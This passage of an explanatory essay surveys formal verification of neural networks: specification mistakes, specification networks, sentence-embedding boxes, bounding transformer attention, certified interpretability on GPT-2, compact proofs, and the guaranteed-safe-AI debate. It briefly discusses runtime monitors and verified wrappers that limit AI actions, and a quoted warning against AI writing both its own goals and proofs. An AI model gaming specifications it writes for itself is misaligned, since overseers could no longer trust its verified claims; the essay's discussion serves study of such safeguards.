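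This mistake is easy to detect, because the opposite claim, that y is above 2.5 for every allowed input, also holds. Some systems routinely try to disprove statements as well as prove them. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* mentions Leanstral, a prover from Mistral AI, which tries to prove the negation of any property it fails to prove. Subtler mistakes, such as a limit in the wrong units, pass such tests.

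The same paper describes an agent that translates programming problems from ordinary language into Lean statements, so models already write specifications too. The SymCrypt team also used agents to formalise cryptographic standards, but found that the work still needs expert design and review. In a *Wired* interview quoted by Xataka, Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind opposes letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to letting candidates set their own exam.

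DeepMind's team tested its specifications by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. In both cases the system proved that the altered code was insecure. If the specifications had been too weak to exclude these bugs, the agents could have proved the faulty code correct. The test is good, but it covers only two bugs, both already known.

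## 2022 to 2026: what the proofs leave uncovered

A correct proof can still be of little use. The proved property may not be what people want from the network, and the networks that worry people most are too large for a verifier. Researchers have addressed both problems, but most of their solutions replace the original guarantee with a narrower or weaker one.

### A stop sign is not a set of pixel changes

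A self-driving car has to brake at stop signs. A proof of local robustness around a photo of a stop sign covers only pictures that differ from that photo by at most ε per pixel, which is a very different set from all pictures of stop signs.

Shifting a black-and-white picture of a stop sign one pixel to the side changes pixels along the edges from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so the shifted picture is at distance 1 from the original. A region that includes the shifted picture must therefore have ε = 1. Because pixel values only range from 0 to 1, that region also includes every other picture of the same size, so no value of ε separates the stop signs from everything else.

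Cordeiro and colleagues describe the problem in terms of the data manifold, the set of inputs a network will encounter in operation. In most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of this set. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example, but a training set can contain hundreds of millions of examples, too many to write into a specification. Vehicle and a similar language, CAISAR, let a property refer to a dataset file instead. This shortens the specification, but it still covers only inputs almost identical to those in the file.

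### Using one network to specify another

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose training a second network to recognise stop signs. If f is the driving network and g is the detector, the property becomes:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. A solver can treat the two networks as one larger set of constraints, so checking the property doesn't require a new kind of verifier. They built a prototype by extending Marabou to accept several networks at once.

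A specification network can also describe which inputs are realistic. An autoencoder usually reconstructs inputs that resemble its training data more accurately than other inputs, so a property can be restricted to inputs with a small reconstruction error.

The tests used very small networks. For handwritten digits, the classifier and the detector both had three hidden layers of ten ReLUs each. For traffic signs, the images had 16 by 16 pixels and the detector had three hidden layers of five ReLUs each. One property required the classifier to name a particular digit or sign whenever the detector recognised it. The property held for all the traffic-sign networks. For the digit networks, the prototype timed out once and found a counterexample in all the remaining cases.

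Neither result is easy to interpret. Xie and colleagues suspect that the traffic-sign networks passed because the images had low resolution. A detector that never outputs "yes" would also satisfy the property, so a user should run a second query to check that it sometimes does. The counterexamples for digits are images on which the two networks' outputs conflict, and either output could be wrong. The verifier searched all possible images, including patterns of noise that the detector classifies as a three.

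Xie and colleagues tested whether the classifier was confident in its answers. They found no counterexample that resembled a real digit when they left out the autoencoder. The examples they show from the test with the autoencoder look much more like digits.

The main assumption is that the specification network is correct. If the detector recognises 98 of 100 stop signs, the proof does not cover the other two. Those are probably the dirty or half-hidden signs, which the driving network is also more likely to miss. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the two networks on different data, preferably with different architectures. They also suggest that regulators or testing organisations could supply reference networks. These could still be wrong, but everyone would be using the same definition.

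Some competition benchmarks put a learned image generator in front of the classifier instead. In one that Ladner and colleagues describe, the generator receives a handwritten digit and a few numbers that control how it slants the digit. The verifier searches over those numbers, so every counterexample is an image that the generator can produce. In another, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property requires the estimated and requested distances to agree. A proof covers every image the generator can produce, but only tests can show how well those images match real ones.

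The specification objection is weaker when the inputs have a physical meaning, as in ACAS Xu. Engineers specified one of its properties incorrectly, but they could recognise the mistake from the counterexamples.

### A box of vectors is not a set of sentences

Text can't be changed slightly the way pixels can, so verifiers need another way to describe similar inputs. safeNLP, the competition's sentence-classifier benchmark, shows the usual approach. One part of it concerns chatbots that must disclose that they aren't human, which requires them to recognise when a user is asking, however the question is phrased. The other part concerns medical questions that a chatbot might answer harmfully.

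The benchmark's designers built each property in four steps:

1. Take a sentence from the class that the network should recognise.
2. Generate variants that are meant to keep its meaning, by changing characters, changing words, or asking the language model Vicuna to rephrase it.
3. Use Sentence-BERT, another language model, to turn each variant into a vector, a list of numbers. The benchmark's vectors have 30 numbers each.
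4. Find the smallest box that contains all these vectors, and require the classifier to give the right label everywhere in it.

The classifier has only 128 ReLUs. Sentence-BERT is much larger, and the proof doesn't cover it.

For example, suppose three variants of "Are you a robot?" have the vectors (0.1, 0.2), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4). The box runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first dimension and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the second. Another paraphrase may have the vector (0.35, 0.2), which is outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover it. "Do you own a robot?" may have the vector (0.2, 0.3), which is inside, so a classifier that correctly distinguishes this question from the paraphrases would violate the property.

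The designers build each box from a limited number of variants, but a box in 30 dimensions has over a billion corners, so most of it may not correspond to any sentence. The 662 violations in the 2026 competition can't be assumed to be sentences that the network misreads, and the 418 proofs don't guarantee that it recognises every paraphrase of 418 sentences. To find out how the network handles sentences, someone would also have to test how often new paraphrases and unrelated sentences fall inside the boxes.

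### Why attention is hard to bound

The larger language models are transformers, and their attention step is difficult for verifiers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying numbers from one with numbers from the other. The softmax function then turns the scores s1, ..., sn into positive weights that add up to 1:

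weight i = e^(si) / (e^(s1) + ... + e^(sn))

The output for a token is the average of other vectors computed from the tokens, using these weights.

A ReLU network multiplies values only by fixed weights, but attention multiplies two values that both depend on the input. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x · x lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as unrelated and gives −1 to 1.

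Softmax adds another source of error. With two scores, each between −1 and 1, either weight can be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.88. If the two values to be averaged are both 10, the output is always exactly 10, because the weights sum to 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range from about 2.4 to 17.6, because it allows both weights to be small or large at once.

The scores may also vary together. If s1 = x + 1 and s2 = x, the first weight is always about 0.73, but for x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.27 to 0.95. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) avoids this by computing the differences between scores first, so that the shared part cancels. The paper's claim that the literature had no sound treatment of softmax for sets of inputs seems too strong. PyRAT's developers list softmax among the functions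 their tool can enclose, as Ladner and colleagues report.

These errors grow from layer to layer, and case splitting helps less than it does with ReLUs, as with other curved functions.

### The largest transformers

The competition's image transformers are deliberately small, with two or three layers and three attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel) per layer. They use a simpler operation in place of layer normalisation, which rescales values by an amount that depends on the input. They classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

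Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, report results for two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. These appear to be the largest transformers with published results of this kind. Many of the properties concern the attention inside the model instead of the text it produces. One property requires an attention head to keep giving the most attention to the same token when the input vectors change slightly.

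To prove this property, the method only has to show that the highest score stays above all the others. It doesn't need to bound softmax, because softmax always gives the highest score the highest weight. In the first layer, the method writes the difference between two scores as a polynomial in the input changes, which preserves the products that interval arithmetic handles badly. GPT-2 normalises its values before it computes the scores, so the method also adds a bound on the resulting error.

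Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that look for repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 prompts with a repeated name. On unchanged inputs, one head behaved as expected on all 60 and the other on 36. When each number in the input vectors could change by up to 0.0005, the method certified the first head on all 60 prompts and the second on only one. This difference is new information about the model, since inspecting a few prompts would suggest that the heads do much the same thing.

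But the regions are extremely small. According to Zhang and colleagues, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest sentence that differs by one token. No other sentence lies in such a region, so the proof covers one real sentence and infinitely many vectors that don't correspond to any text.

To verify the whole model, the method handles deeper layers by approximating the earlier ones with a linear function, and it must bound the error. Zhang and colleagues have a formula for a valid bound, but for the reported results they estimated the error from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call the results sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests. A sample can miss the largest error, though, so these results aren't proofs, as a verifier's "holds" should be. The first-layer results don't depend on this estimate.

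On the larger model, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes for each. A search for violations found none in 90.9% of cases, so the method probably failed to certify many cases where the property holds. These results don't show whether the model's answers are true or harmless. Verifying that would require definitions of "true" and "harmless", even with a verifier that could handle much larger models.

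### Compact proofs from an understanding of the network

A verifier normally has no information about how a network solves its task, so it may have to check a very large number of cases. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether a human explanation of the network could shorten the proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find which algorithm a trained network has learned.

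They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with one attention head and no ReLUs. There are 64^4 possible inputs (about 16.8 million), few enough for a computer to test each transformer on all of them and find its exact accuracy. The average was 99.92%.

The trained networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. On average, attention increases by a factor of about 3.4 when a number increases by 1. Even if the input is 63 and three copies of 62, the 63 gets about 53% of the attention.

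Gross and colleagues used this explanation to design 102 ways of proving a lower limit on a network's accuracy. These are some of the average results:

| Proof strategy | Accuracy guaranteed | Approximate number of arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also avoid checking all combinations of three numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
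| The same, without the averaging trick described below | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 31.6% | 2 million |

The second strategy works because attention computes an average. To show that the network is right about (10, 20, 50, 30), for example, a proof only needs to check simpler inputs such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30). The result for the original input is an average of the results for the simpler ones, so if the right answer scores highest in each of them, it also scores highest for the original.

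Shorter proofs have to bound different parts of the network separately, which can lose a lot of information. Suppose one part contributes 5y and another contributes −5y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is −0.1 or 0.1. The sum is never below −0.1, but adding the separate minimums, 0 and −5.1, gives a bound of only −5.1. The averaging trick moves the average effect of y from the second part to the first, where it cancels, and recovers the bound of −0.1. This trick alone raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

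The shorter proofs tended to give better guarantees when the simplified explanation matched the network more closely. Researchers can therefore grade explanations by the proofs they support. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a general method and lists papers by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further work on it.

I think this is a better use of compact proofs than certification, at least for now. If someone runs such a network on 10,000 random inputs and it makes no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.03%. A proof that accuracy is at least 70% is certain, but sampling takes little work and gives a much tighter bound on average accuracy over random inputs.

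The approach also has trouble with small errors that follow no known pattern. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 effects, each of which may change the result by 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1, in case all the signs are the same. In the transformers, simplifying each of several matrices separately made the proven limit on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a major obstacle in deeper networks, where there may be no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

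### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, had already proposed a way to do this in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). The paper, by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, describes heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to.

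Suppose a later layer multiplies the two ReLU outputs of the example network, and both inputs are uniformly random between −1 and 1. Each ReLU output averages 1/3, so treating them as independent gives an estimate of 1/9, or about 0.11, for their average product. The true average is 1/12, or about 0.08. When z1 is close to 2, z2 must be close to 0, and noticing this is a reason to lower the estimate. A heuristic argument is always open to this kind of revision. Christiano and colleagues left the general rule for combining such arguments as an open problem.

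Because the estimate comes from the network's weights, it might reveal a failure too rare to appear in random tests. But the method doesn't limit how wrong the estimate can be.

Conformal prediction, which NNV and its Python successor n2v offer, gives a guarantee only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If someone calibrates a driving network on summer roads, the guarantee doesn't apply in snow.

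| Method | What it claims | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sound verification | Every input in the set satisfies the property | – |
| Bounds with a sampled error estimate | The same, if the estimate is large enough | Certainty that the bound is valid |
| Conformal prediction | A new random input satisfies the property with, say, 99% probability | Rare inputs, attacks and changed conditions |
| Heuristic arguments | This is the best estimate from the arguments so far | Any guaranteed limit on the error |

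### Weights, outputs and surroundings

People can sometimes avoid the problem of scale by proving something other than a property of the network's weights. The example network illustrates the options:

| Subject of the proof | Example | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | y ≤ 2 for every allowed input | Bound every combination of ReLU phases |
| One output | The output for (0.5, −1) is at most 1.5 | Run the network once |
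| The surroundings | A program that replaces y with the smaller of y and 1.5 never passes on more than 1.5 | Check the program, whatever the network does |

The second option works for a network of any size, but only if its outputs have a precise test of correctness. Lean provides such a test for the proofs that language models write, but none exists for medical advice.

The third option also works for a network of any size, but it guarantees only what the surrounding program controls. The program in the table changes the correct output for (1, 1) from 2 to 1.5, and it doesn't correct a network that outputs 0 when it should output 1. Still, a small verified program that limits what an AI system can do may be more useful than a proof about a tiny region of its inputs.

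### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, extends this kind of reasoning to advanced AI. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the approach, with Dalrymple as its director.

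The car in the crosswind is a small example. The world model is the car's equations of motion and the limits on wind and sensor error, the specification is that the car stays on the road, and the verifier is Marabou together with the theorem prover.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols and not the physical world, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model accurately. A proof that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, would need an adequate model of the human body.

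The car example shows why the first point matters even in a simple case. The proof assumes that the wind changes by at most 1 per step. If it changes by 1.5, every step in the proof is still valid, but the car's possible distance from the centre rises from 3 to 3.5, which is beyond the edge of the road.

Supporters can reply that the guarantee was always relative to the world model, and that the model can include its own uncertainty. A more cautious model is more likely to be true, but it makes safety harder to prove. If engineers allowed for wind changes of up to 1.5, for example, the network's own limit would have to fall from 1.25 to 0.75 to keep the car on the road, which would require a more precise controller. If the wind could change by 2.25, this argument would leave the controller no margin.

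Another reply is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simple safe mode when the world model's predictions fail. A car can stop if the monitor detects the problem early enough. Monitoring is much less useful for actions that can't be undone, such as releasing a dangerous molecule.

I find Dickson's objection strong for an AI system that acts freely among people, because both the world model and the specification would have to describe human behaviour. It is much weaker for software. The Signal proofs also depend on a world model, but that model describes a processor, which engineers designed to follow written rules. AI agents can now write millions of lines of proof, so the verifier may be the easiest of the three components to build. People still have to decide whether the world model is accurate, which is harder for a hospital or an economy because neither has a complete set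 of written rules to check the model against.
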